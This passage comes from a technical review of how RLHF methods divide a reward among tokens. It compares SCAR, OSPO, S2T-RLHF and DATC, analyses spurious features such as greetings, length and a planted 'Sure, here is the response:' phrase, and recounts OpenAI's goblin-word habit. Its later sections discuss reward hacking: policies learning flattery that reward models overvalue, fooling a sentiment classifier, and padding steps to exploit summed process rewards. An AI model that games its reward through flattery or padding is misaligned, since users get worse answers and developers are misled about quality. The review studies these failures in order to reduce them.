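| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 |
| "Sydney is the largest city," | 0 |
| "but not the capital." | −3 |
| "Sydney is the largest city, but not the capital." | 1 |

The second unit scores badly alone because it is a fragment, but it improves the reply when it follows the first. It contributes −3 if added first and +1 if added second, so its Shapley value is the average, −1. The first unit contributes 0 if added first and +4 if added second, so its Shapley value is 2.

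After writing the first unit, the policy can stop with a total of 0 or add the second unit for a total of 1. Adding it is clearly better. These are the rewards if it does:

| Division | First unit | Second unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole score at the end | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Differences between prefix scores | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| SCAR, α = 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.6 | 1 |
| SCAR, α = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

If the policy stops instead, every reward is 0. With α = 1, adding the second unit therefore gets a reward of −1 and stopping gets 0, so PPO trains the policy to stop. The second unit also adds 2 points to the first unit's reward, but these don't affect the choice because they come earlier in the text.

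The second unit's reward is α × (−1) + (1 − α) × 1 = 1 − 2α, which is negative when α is above 0.5. SCAR's experiments used an α of 0.8 for film reviews and instructions and 1.0 for summaries.

An accurate value function doesn't correct the mistake. If the policy adds the second unit half the time and α is 0.8, the expected later reward after the first unit is −0.3. Adding the second unit then has an advantage of −0.3, and stopping has +0.3. Under the original reward, the advantages would be +0.5 and −0.5.

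Crediting every token with all the rewards in the response, including earlier ones, would remove the error, but the Shapley values would then have no effect. The rewards always sum to the original score, so every token would get the same credit.

RED doesn't have this problem because each unit's reward depends only on the text up to that point. The first unit gets 0 whether or not the second follows. SCAR gives the first unit 2α if the second follows and 0 if it doesn't. A difference of potentials can't take two values at the same step, so SCAR doesn't have the guarantee. ABC doesn't have it either, because its shares also depend on the finished response.

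The counterexample shows what can happen, but not how often. It requires a unit that scores badly when the other units are blanked out but helps in context, which seems plausible for clauses that begin with "but" or refer back to an earlier noun. SCAR's gains suggest that such errors didn't dominate in the three tasks. The theorem doesn't guarantee those gains, however, because PPO can move away from the best policy even when the reward totals are right.

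### Redistributing the advantage

Other methods leave the reward alone and change how much of the response's advantage each token receives. Owen-Shapley policy optimization (OSPO), from Nath and colleagues, does this for GRPO. It calculates a credit φ for each phrase, assigns it to the phrase's tokens, and gives token t an advantage of

Aₜ = A × T × φₜ / Σφ

where A is the response's GRPO advantage, T is the number of tokens, and Σφ is the sum of all the tokens' credits. The factor T keeps the average token advantage equal to A, so that long responses don't get weaker updates.

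The formula works as intended when A is positive, but when A is negative it penalizes the most useful phrases most. Suppose a search query does worse than the rest of its group and has an advantage of −1. If it contains two equally long phrases that contributed 0.3 and 0.1 to its score, the first gets −1.5 and the second −0.5. Tokens with higher credit therefore get higher advantages only in responses with a positive advantage, although Nath and colleagues state that they always do.

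OSPO has also been described as potential-based shaping, which preserves the optimal policy. But OSPO multiplies an advantage by a weight instead of adding a difference of potentials, so it lacks that guarantee even though it keeps the average advantage at A.

OSPO nonetheless did much better than GRPO at rewriting product searches, as measured by NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant products appear nearer the top. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, OSPO scored 0.522 to GRPO's 0.418 on Amazon searches, and 0.436 to 0.379 on fashion searches. OSPO also beat PPO, by 0.361 to 0.333 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 0.422 to 0.403 with a 3-billion-parameter one.

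The choice of fragments mattered a lot. OSPO normally scores only unbroken runs of phrases. When Nath and colleagues allowed gaps, NDCG fell to 0.113, compared with 0.782 for the best setting in the same experiments. SCAR's fragments also have gaps, but SCAR fills them with blanks and uses a different scorer.

Nath and colleagues also tested OSPO with a reward model trained on preferences, a setup closer to ordinary RLHF than their product search task. The policy summarized customers' tastes, and OSPO assigned credit to sentences. A judge model gave OSPO a win rate of 49.1% against 42.5% for GRPO, and 53.3% against 28.9% for supervised fine-tuning. These leads are less decisive than OSPO's gains in product search.

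Chen and colleagues argue against assigning credit as finely as possible. They point out that people usually react to a claim or a refusal, and that a noisy judgment of a whole response gives little information about single tokens. Dividing the reward too finely can amplify the noise. Their method, S2T-RLHF, therefore divides the reward first among sentences and then among tokens.

To measure a sentence's influence, the method replaces it with several alternatives and records how the reward and the sentence's internal representation change. It fits a linear relation between the two, which gives each sentence a direction in which changes to its representation raise the reward. Then it applies a rule based on *Nash bargaining*, a theory of how parties divide a joint gain. The rule seeks to maximize the sum of log uᵢ, where uᵢ measures how well sentence i's direction agrees with a weighted combination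 of all the sentences' directions. Because the logarithm falls steeply near zero, the rule discourages combinations that make any uᵢ very small.

Each sentence gets a share of the reward in proportion to uᵢ. A small network then divides that share among the sentence's tokens. In practice, these shares adjust the PPO advantage within set limits. The network is trained along with the policy and needs no token-level labels.

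The sentence shares are all positive by construction, so even a false sentence gets positive credit when the response has a positive score. The Shapley value can give such a sentence negative credit if the reward model detects the error.

Chen and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on Anthropic's preference data. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, S2T-RLHF won more comparisons than it lost against standard RLHF, ABC and SCAR. It lost 36.5% of comparisons to standard RLHF, 38.0% to ABC and 43.1% to SCAR, and about a tenth were ties. Its lead over SCAR was about 5 percentage points.

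The experiments support the argument about stability better than they support coarse credit in general. Token-only credit was more prone to instability early in training than sentence-only credit, especially with aggressive settings, but it reached a higher final reward. It also came closer to the full method when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The full method lost 41.6% of comparisons with the token-only version and 35.4% with the sentence-only version. With a reward model as the judge, those losses were nearly equal, at 43.5% and 44.6%.

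### Using the reward model's gradient

A reward model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Differentiating the score with respect to a token's embedding gives an estimate of how the score would change if another token replaced it. One backward pass through the reward model gives these estimates for every position in a complete response, so the model doesn't have to score fragments.

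Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, combine these estimates with the policy's own probabilities. For each possible token b at a position, let C(b) be its estimated effect on the score minus the policy's average there. If the policy wrote token a, their method, DATC, calculates

d = [p(a) C(a) − Σ p(b)² C(b)] / σ

where p is the policy's probability for a token, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and σ is the scale that GRPO uses to normalize rewards. The first term asks whether the written token is better than average. The second accounts for the other tokens, whose probabilities fall when this one rises. If d is positive, making the written token more likely should raise the score.

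DATC then gives token t the advantage

Aₜ = A × T × softmaxₜ(A d / τ)

The softmax turns the values of A × d into positive shares that add up to 1, and multiplying by T makes the weights average 1. A large τ keeps the weights close to equal, as in plain GRPO. In the main experiments, DATC raises τ as needed to keep the weights between ¼ and 4.

Suppose the policy names Canberra with probability 0.8 and Sydney with probability 0.2, and the gradient suggests that Canberra is worth 6 points more. The average is then 1.2 points below Canberra and 4.8 above Sydney. Let σ and τ be 1, and leave out the rescaling of d that DATC performs within each response. If a reply consists of a greeting and a city, and the greeting has no effect on the score, the result is:

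| Reply | Unit | d | Weight | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (A = +1) | "Great question!" | 0 | 0.81 | +0.81 |
| Correct (A = +1) | "Canberra" | 0.38 | 1.19 | +1.19 |
| Wrong (A = −1) | "Great question!" | 0 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| Wrong (A = −1) | "Sydney" | −1.54 | 1.65 | −1.65 |

DATC puts more of the reward on the right answer and more of the penalty on the wrong one. It avoids OSPO's problem with below-average responses because A also appears inside the softmax, so when A is negative, the token with the lowest d gets the largest share of the penalty.

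Hu and colleagues prove that these weights give a larger predicted improvement in the score than GRPO's equal weights. The prediction assumes that the score changes linearly and ignores the parameters that positions share. Over 100 batches, they found a rank correlation of 0.62 between this prediction and one that accounted for shared parameters. Both predictions use the same gradients, so the comparison doesn't test whether the gradients are right.

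They tested DATC with two model families, each starting either from a base model after light fine-tuning or from the developer's instruction-tuned version. Training used 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. GPT-4.1 judged the win rates, and the DATC figures are means over three seeds:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, GRPO | AlpacaEval, DATC | Arena-Hard, GRPO | Arena-Hard, DATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
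| Qwen3 14B, base | 37.4% | 49.6% | 28.5% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3 14B, instruction-tuned | 72.8% | 73.7% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 9.7% | 12.6% | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 21.6% | 27.1% | 8.4% | 9.4% |

DATC came out ahead in all four settings, but the gains vary widely. For the instruction-tuned Qwen model, they are smaller than the standard deviation between DATC's own seeds. The largest gains came with the base Qwen model, which is also the only one that Hu and colleagues used to compare different kinds of credit:

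| Training of Qwen3 14B, base | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning only | 7.0% | 3.2% |
| GRPO | 37.4% | 28.5% |
| DATC | 49.6% | 39.3% |
| DATC with shuffled weights | 32.6% | 27.0% |
| DATC using only the size of the gradients | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| RED | 13.2% | 22.3% |

The shuffled version keeps each response's weights but assigns them to random positions. It did worse than GRPO, which suggests that the gain depends on putting the weights on the right tokens and that uneven weights don't help by themselves.

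Ignoring the direction of the gradients was far more damaging, and left the model worse than it was before reinforcement learning. That version gives extra weight to positions where the score is sensitive, regardless of whether the planned update would raise or lower the score.

The shuffling result is consistent with RED's success under noise because shuffling removed more information. It entirely removed the connection between weight and position, while RED's noisy rewards still contained the original ones, and the noise could average out over many samples.

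RED's result here is harder to reconcile with Li and colleagues' experiments, in which RED consistently raised the reward. Those gains were largest with PPO, whose value function can learn to offset a misleading prefix score, whereas GRPO has no value function. The reward models also differ, and a reward model trained on complete responses may not score prefixes sensibly.

Human judges agreed with the automatic ones. For each of 120 prompts, seven people voted for the best of four anonymous answers. By majority, DATC won 65.0% of the prompts, GRPO 16.7%, P2T (another method based on reward-model gradients) 15.0%, and RED 3.3%.

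### Compute and model size

The methods differ more in cost than in the size of the models that researchers have trained with them:

| Method | Largest policy trained | Main extra work |
|---|---|---|
| RED | 8 billion parameters | Reading a score at every token during the same reward-model pass |
| RTO | 8 billion | Training a DPO model first, then running it on each response |
| SCAR | 7 billion | Scoring many fragments of each response |
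| OSPO | 7 billion | About 13–40 extra searches for a typical fashion query |
| S2T-RLHF | 9 billion | Scoring versions of the response with replaced sentences |
| DATC | 14 billion | One backward pass through the reward model for each response |

SCAR takes more computing time when it assigns credit to smaller units. On summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens as the units and 7 with phrases. The two versions reached similar rewards, although Cao and colleagues could run each only once for this comparison. For the same GPU time, the phrase version earned higher rewards than ABC and standard RLHF, while the token version earned lower rewards than ABC.

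DATC increased total GPU time by only 5.7% to 9.1% over GRPO, but it needs access to the reward model's internals, and the policy and reward model must split text into the same tokens. OSPO needs only scores, so it can work with a search engine that returns nothing else. Its extra scoring is fast in search but slower with a large reward model.

The DATC experiments and SCAR's instruction-following experiment trained only a small set of added parameters and left the original weights unchanged. Their responses were also fairly short, with limits of 2,048 tokens for DATC and 256 for SCAR. Longer responses would widen the gap in compute, because RED and DATC would still need only one pass through the reward model, while the number of passes SCAR needs grows quadratically. With SCAR, a response ten times as long, split into units of the same size, would need about a hundred times as many passes.

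## Do spurious features absorb credit?

Spurious features do absorb credit, but how they do so depends on whether training is offline or on-policy. Offline training learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so a greeting gains credit if it is more common in the preferred responses. On-policy training learns from responses the current policy has just written, and a greeting that doesn't affect their scores gains no credit on average. However, the scores usually come from a reward model that was trained offline. If that model learned an accidental association between greetings and preferred responses, on-policy training will reward the policy for writing greetings.

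### Credit by association

Suppose two writers answer questions about capital cities, and raters compare one reply from each. The careful writer opens with "Great question!" 80% of the time and names the right city 90% of the time. The hasty writer opens that way 20% of the time and is right 50% of the time. Raters ignore the greeting, pick the correct reply, and choose at random if both are right or both are wrong.

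The careful writer's reply wins 70% of the time. The greeting therefore appears in 62% of the chosen replies and 38% of the rejected ones, although no rater cared about it. DPO's first update uses coefficients of ±0.05, so the greeting gets an average credit of 0.05 × (0.62 − 0.38) = 0.012 per pair.

Whether this credit lasts depends on how well the model can recognize correct replies. Once one knows which replies are correct, the greeting doesn't help predict the rater's choice, so a model that could always recognize correct replies would eventually stop using it. A model that couldn't recognize them at all would keep giving the greeting a bonus of log(0.676/0.324) ≈ 0.74 points under the Bradley-Terry formula, because when only one reply in a pair has the greeting, that reply wins 67.6% of the time. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases.

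Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) studies DPO with a simplified policy whose log probabilities are weighted sums of features. Core features determine the preference, and spurious ones only accompany it. A spurious feature can gain weight because it is more common in the winners, or because it correlates with a core feature, which the paper calls *leakage*. Both are properties of the population the pairs come from, so a larger sample only makes the estimates of them more precise.

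### Why fresh samples behave differently

The careful writer's skill was a hidden cause of both the greetings and the correct answers. In on-policy training, the policy writes every response and samples each greeting at random from its own probabilities, so each greeting is in effect a small randomized experiment.

A greeting that doesn't affect the score is not reinforced on average, even when all tokens get equal credit. The policy may greet more often on easy questions, which makes greetings correlate with high scores across all its replies. This correlation doesn't reinforce greeting, because the updates for and against greeting cancel on average within each prompt.

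If a reward model adds the 0.74 points from the two-writer data to replies with the greeting, the greeting's advantage at even odds is +0.37. This credit is correct for the reward in use, so more samples won't average it away. Under the KL-penalized objective with β at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the starting odds of greeting by exp(0.74/0.1), or about 1,600. A policy that started at even odds would end up greeting more than 99.9% of the time. Training usually stops well short of that optimum, but it moves the policy in that direction.

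### A planted phrase

With real data, it is hard to know how strong an accidental association is, or whether raters actually liked the feature. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, avoided this uncertainty by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in Anthropic's preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness. They treat the phrase as sycophantic wording, though it does little more than announce an answer.

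The phrase helps even a model that judges the content perfectly to predict these labels, because the researchers placed it according to the label. If they added it to each response independently, it appears only in the chosen response in 64% of pairs and only in the rejected response in 4%. When just one response has the phrase, the odds are therefore 16 to 1 that it is the chosen one, so the best-fitting reward model would add log 16, or about 2.8 points, for the phrase.

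For the test, they added it to chosen and rejected responses with the same probability of 30%, so that it no longer indicated the better one. The changes below are relative to the same type of reward model trained on unmodified data:

| Reward model | Accuracy, same dataset | Change | Accuracy, four other datasets | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.2% | −11.4 | 53.9% | −5.8 |
| GoalRM | 62.2% | −8.9 | 56.9% | −3.8 |
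| InfoRM | 66.8% | −4.0 | 57.3% | −2.5 |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | −1.7 | 61.2% | −1.1 |

The standard model's drop is about as large as the phrase could plausibly cause. When the phrase is added to each test response independently, exactly one response has it in 42% of pairs. If the phrase decided the model's choice in all of those pairs, accuracy on them would be 50%, and overall accuracy would fall from 70.6% to about 62%. The measured accuracy is slightly lower than that. However, the phrase may have been unusually easy to learn, because the researchers had first trained the starting model to open 80% of its own replies with it.

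GoalRM adds a training objective that contrasts preferred and rejected responses, and InfoRM limits how much information the score can draw on. Yang and colleagues' CausalRM splits the model's internal representation in two and computes the score from only one part. An additional network is trained to predict the preference from the other part, while the representation is trained to make that network fail.

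The labels don't mark the phrase as irrelevant, so CausalRM's resistance to it must come from these restrictions on the representation. Resistance to one phrase doesn't guarantee good results elsewhere. InfoRM was fairly resistant to the planted phrase, but in a separate mathematics experiment by Yang and colleagues, PPO training with an InfoRM reward model lowered the policy's accuracy from 66.9% to 48.0%.

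### Length, lists and jargon

Length is the best-known naturally occurring spurious feature. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) measured its influence on the hard pairs of the RM-Bench benchmark, in which the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. For a standard reward model with 2 billion parameters, the correlation between length and score was 0.488, so length could account for about 24% of the variation in scores. The model picked the better response in 33.6% of these pairs, well below chance.

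Their alternative builds the score from sparse, non-negative factors, which lowered its correlation with length to 0.123. But its accuracy on the hard pairs was only about 36%, calculated from the reported averages. Removing most of the correlation therefore corrected few of the mistakes, perhaps because the formatting was still misleading.

Reward models don't always score longer responses higher. On mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues found that the reward models they compared with CausalRM gave longer solutions markedly lower scores. This would make sense if the bias comes from associations in the training data, since long answers may be thorough in one dataset and confused in another.

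A correlation can't separate the effect of length from the effects of whatever accompanies it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore rewrote answers to change one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. A language model first exaggerated the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewritten versions excludes the side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, for 100 questions per feature.

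The tested models chose the list version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Reward models' choices conflicted with the majority more than 50% of the time for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time for lists, because people liked the lists too. List formatting may therefore be a real improvement for some questions rather than a spurious feature.

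Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 response pairs from the reward models' training data. Raters chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one response had one, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it.

Some of the apparent amplification from 65.5% to 89.5% doesn't require any error by the reward model. A 65.5% preference corresponds to a bonus of 0.64 points. If two responses are otherwise equal, a bonus of any size makes the list version win every time, because the response with the higher score always wins. Win rates on such pairs therefore show the direction of a bias much better than its size.

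The correlations are harder to dismiss. On the rewritten pairs, the features correlated on average +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Credit by association could produce this disagreement. In ordinary data, for example, jargon may appear in better answers because it accompanies expertise, but readers don't want it added to an otherwise identical answer.

Different reward models may also have different biases. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) found that a reward model from the Skywork series gave lower scores to confident wording and extra formatting, while ArmoRM gave higher scores to both. But each feature was tested on only two pairs. The Skywork model was also trained on the same data collection as the reward models that favoured lists in Bharadwaj and colleagues' much larger test, so its apparent bias against formatting may be an artefact of the few examples tested.

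Both the rewriting study and the DPO theory suggest adding pairs that break the association. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs that labelled the version with the exaggerated feature as worse. After this training, the models' conflicts with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' and people's rates of choosing the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Anyone using this method has to know in advance that the feature is unwelcome, which is doubtful for lists.

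Moya and colleagues instead use *ties*, pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in a spurious feature. For the greeting, a tie would be the same answer with and without "Great question!", with each version equally likely to be labelled the winner. Constructing ties requires knowing which feature to vary. If the policy's implicit reward is higher for one version by a margin m, training on the tie reduces that preference with a strength proportional to tanh(m/2). A margin of 0.74 gives about 35% of the maximum strength, and a margin of zero gives none. Ties with the largest margins should therefore be the most useful for training, and in their experiments these ties reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ones.

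### Scoring every one-word answer

These tests start from a suspected bias, but a search through the vocabulary can also find biases nobody suspected. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Llama 3 scored about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma scored about 256,000. Each response was a single token, so the score did not have to be divided among tokens.

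The rankings partly agreed but differed strikingly at the extremes, even between models from the same developer. One model's highest-scoring words included "LOVE" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. Another model ranked "freedom" first. The first model gave its lowest scores mostly to violent words and slurs, and the second mostly to fragments of computer code.

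Some names for groups of people also scored very badly. The second model gave "homosexuals" a lower score than almost any other token. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training responses. This would be the two-writer problem with the sign reversed, since a word would score low because of the text around it. They didn't test this explanation by changing the training data.

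They also found that common words tended to score higher than rare ones. Positive words are more common in English, so they controlled for how positive each word was. With this control, the effect remained statistically significant in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" question, in two for "best thing" and in eight for "worst thing". One possible cause is that reward models start as language models, which have learned to give common words higher probabilities.

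A word's score as a complete reply is its marginal contribution when it is added first. This score is only a partial guide to the word's credit in a longer reply, as the Canberra example showed with "not Sydney." One-word replies are also unlike most of what these models saw in training.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies stock phrases in complete replies. One test added a warning such as "This response may be harmful or misleading" to the better answer and a statement that the response was helpful and safe to the worse one. In one example, this reversed a reward model's choice between two dates for the signing of the Declaration of Independence. The experiments included only cases where the choice reversed, so they don't show how often this happens. A person might also reasonably lose some trust in an answer that comes with such a warning.

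The same work traced the reversals to individual tokens. When an added phrase had changed the choice, the method identified that phrase, but when a paraphrase had changed it, the attribution spread over many words. A bias towards a fixed phrase is therefore easier to locate than a bias towards a style of writing.

Nadaf tested attribution inside the network by comparing how much each layer component contributed to a reward model's score with how much the score changed when the component's activity was replaced. The rank correlations, averaged over three example pairs per model, were −0.26 and −0.03 for the two reward models. A large measured contribution therefore did not indicate that changing the component would change the score much.

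### Explicit and implicit reward models

The reward models discussed so far are *explicit*, meaning that an extra output layer produces the score. A policy trained with DPO is an *implicit* reward model, because its tokens' implicit rewards add up to a score for the response. Both kinds can use the same starting model, data and loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, argue that implicit reward models rely more on the exact tokens in a response than explicit ones do.

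An example with one-token answers shows why. Suppose annotators preferred "Yes" to "No" in the training data, and the test is whether the model ranks "Sure" above "Nope". As in the paper's analysis, training changes only the final layer and leaves the internal representations fixed.

An explicit model scores its internal state after reading the answer. If the state after "Sure" resembles the state after "Yes", raising the score of one also raises the score of the other. An implicit model's update raises the logit of "Yes" and lowers that of "No", but leaves those of "Sure" and "Nope" unchanged, so the gap between "Sure" and "Nope" never changes. If "Yes" is already more probable than "No", the update also makes "Sure" less probable, because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

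Razin and colleagues prove that under these conditions, an implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at 50%, while an explicit model can rank the pairs correctly if its representations capture the tokens' meaning. In an experiment with longer responses and no frozen parameters, they trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. Both reached perfect accuracy on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing, so training had pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

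This experiment used only four wordings of agreement and four of disagreement. For a more realistic test, they trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, either on UltraFeedback's general chat preferences or on mathematics preferences:

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish | 66.5% | 60.2% |
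| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row is the clearest evidence for the theory, because two models that were equally good on familiar mathematics differed by 47 points when the mathematics was written differently. The chat results are less clear. Explicit models were more accurate on paraphrases and translations, but their accuracy fell further from its level on the original responses, by 8.7 points against 4.4 for the implicit models. Razin and colleagues reply that ordinary test responses already express familiar ideas in new words, so the implicit models' weakness shows up there too. When models trained on chat were tested on mathematics and code, the implicit ones did better, which the theory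 doesn't explain.

Implicit models evidently don't need to learn to write good responses in order to recognize them. This counts against another explanation for the gap, that implicit models have a harder job because they must learn to do both. The researchers tested this explanation by training models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Implicit models judged 99.3% of new examples correctly, slightly more than explicit models did, but couldn't write a single correct route.

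Relying on meaning also has a disadvantage when features are spurious. An explicit model that has learned a bonus for "Great question!" would probably extend it to "What a thoughtful question!", whereas an implicit model would be more likely to tie the bonus to the original words. The paraphrase tests measured how well each kind of model ranks responses, not how much credit each gives to flattery, so they don't show which is safer in this respect.

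### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a verbal habit spread through several generations of its models. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

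The increase with GPT-5.4 was larger and was concentrated among users who had selected a personality called Nerdy. Its instructions called for playful language and an "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate elsewhere.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for outputs with these words, so on-policy training could reinforce them.

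Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the creature words became more common by nearly the same proportion with and without them. Later supervised training used some of the model's outputs as examples, which made the model even more likely to use these words. OpenAI found many goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons in GPT-5.5's training examples, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

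OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered training data that contained them. GPT-5.5 started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress these mentions.

Because the parameters are shared, the habit would be expected to spread beyond Nerdy, as it did. If training adds about 0.7 to the logit of a rare word, the word's probability doubles, whether it was 1 in 1,000 with the instructions or 1 in 100,000 without them. OpenAI's measurements fit this pattern, although they don't identify which parameters changed. Reusing outputs as training examples also let the habit spread between models, which helps explain why references to goblins persisted after the personality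 was removed.

The case is much weaker evidence about token-level credit. OpenAI compared whole outputs, and those with a goblin may have been more playful throughout. The reward could have been for that style, which also made the word more likely to appear. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in otherwise identical outputs would separate the two explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test. The 76.2% is also a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how much extra reward the words received.

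OpenAI also doesn't describe how its training divided rewards among tokens. If the reward was higher because of the word itself, even a perfect division would have given "goblin" positive credit. If the reward was higher only because of the playful style, on-policy training would, on average, have credited the word only for its own effect on the score, including the effect of any playful text it led to. Something else would then have caused the spread of goblins, such as parameters that creature words share with the rest of the playful style.

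## Does finer credit reduce reward hacking?

Finer credit can stop irrelevant tokens from gaining credit by accident. It doesn't correct a reward model that scores the wrong things, and it may help a policy exploit such a model sooner. Existing experiments don't show which effect is larger.

### Accidental credit and faulty scores

Wang, Tian and colleagues' survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines the *proxy gap* as the true value of an output minus its measured reward, and lists finer credit among the possible remedies for reward hacking. Yang, Jiang and colleagues are more cautious in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). They say dense rewards can keep individual steps on track, but every reward component developers add also gives the policy something new to exploit.

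The Canberra response illustrates both views. Under the reward model that ignores greetings, the full response scores 4. An equal split gives "Great question!" 1.33 of those points, and the Shapley value gives it none, so finer credit removes the mistake. Under the reward model that favours praise, the response scores 6, and the greeting's Shapley value is 1.5. A more exact calculation would not lower that figure, because the greeting did raise the score. The policy therefore still learns to flatter, but an auditor can see from the 1.5 points that this reward model rewards praise, which the total of 6 doesn't show.

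Finer credit can prevent more accidental credit in offline training than in on-policy training, because accidental credit averages out over enough on-policy samples, while collecting more offline pairs of the same kind doesn't remove it.

If the reward model is faulty, removing noise also makes its errors easier to learn. Suppose the greeting adds 1.5 points to any reply, naming the right city adds 4, and everything else makes scores vary with a standard deviation of 3. With only whole-response scores, about 32 replies with the greeting and 32 without are needed for the difference between their averages to be twice its standard error. For the city, about 5 of each are enough. A method that measured each contribution exactly would need one reply for either.

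Noise thus delays the learning of small effects more than large ones. If a reward model's undeserved bonuses are smaller than its deserved ones, a model trained with coarse credit learns good habits sooner than bad ones, and developers who stop training early may avoid much of the flattery. Finer credit shortens the gap between the two, but it also speeds up the learning of good habits, and the undeserved bonuses may not be small.

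Chen and colleagues argue that Shapley credits follow the reward model's scores so closely that they can be sensitive to noise in those scores, and that dividing a reward too finely can spread the reward model's local quirks into training. But they also attribute a bias towards length to whole-response rewards, because a longer sentence contains more tokens and so has more influence on the update.

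### What a reward-KL curve can show

Cao and colleagues offer some evidence that SCAR doesn't cause hacking. For the film-review task, they plotted average reward during training against the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. Reward was higher with SCAR than with standard RLHF at the same KL divergence. They conclude that SCAR's improvements are genuine and don't involve gibberish or text unlike the reference model's.

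The curve supports the claim about gibberish better than the claim about real improvement. Gibberish would add a lot to the divergence, so a policy that stays close can't be producing much of it. But the reward on the vertical axis is the score from the sentiment classifier, which training was maximizing, so the curve would look just as good if the policy had found an easy way to fool the classifier.

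Flattery can raise the reward while adding little divergence from the reference model. If the reference model writes "Great question!" half the time, a policy that always writes it adds only log 2, or about 0.69, to the divergence, however long the rest of the reply is. If the phrase earns a bonus of 1.5 points, the average reward rises by 0.75. The phrase is fluent and familiar, so the policy's distance from the reference model would not look suspicious.

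A more informative plot would put an independent measure of quality on the vertical axis, to show whether quality really improved as the reward rose or fell because the policy was hacking the reward. The Anthropic experiment in the first section did something similar with a second reward model, although two reward models trained on similar data can share a bias.

Cao and colleagues plotted their curve only for film reviews, not for the two tasks whose reward models were trained on human preferences. On summarization, one of those two tasks, a language-model judge favoured SCAR by much less than SCAR's reward scores predicted. Part of the gain may have been specific to the reward model, but a noisy judge would also narrow the lead.

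### Adding up step scores or taking the lowest

Mathematics is a better test because a checker can show when highly rewarded answers stop being correct. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking with a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution instead of the whole. They trained the model on people's labels of which steps were correct.

The usual credit for a step is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. A solution's total can grow with its number of steps, so the policy can gain by writing more steps of any kind that scores well. One solution from training had three planning steps followed by six calculation steps that contained errors. Summing gave the first planning step a credit of +2.54 and the first wrong step −1.07. The update therefore made planning more likely and calculation less likely, although the planning had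 led to a wrong answer.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. Researchers already did this when they used process reward models to choose among finished solutions, picking the one whose worst step scored highest. In training, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get zero. Here is an invented three-step solution with a mistake in the middle:

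| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.9 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
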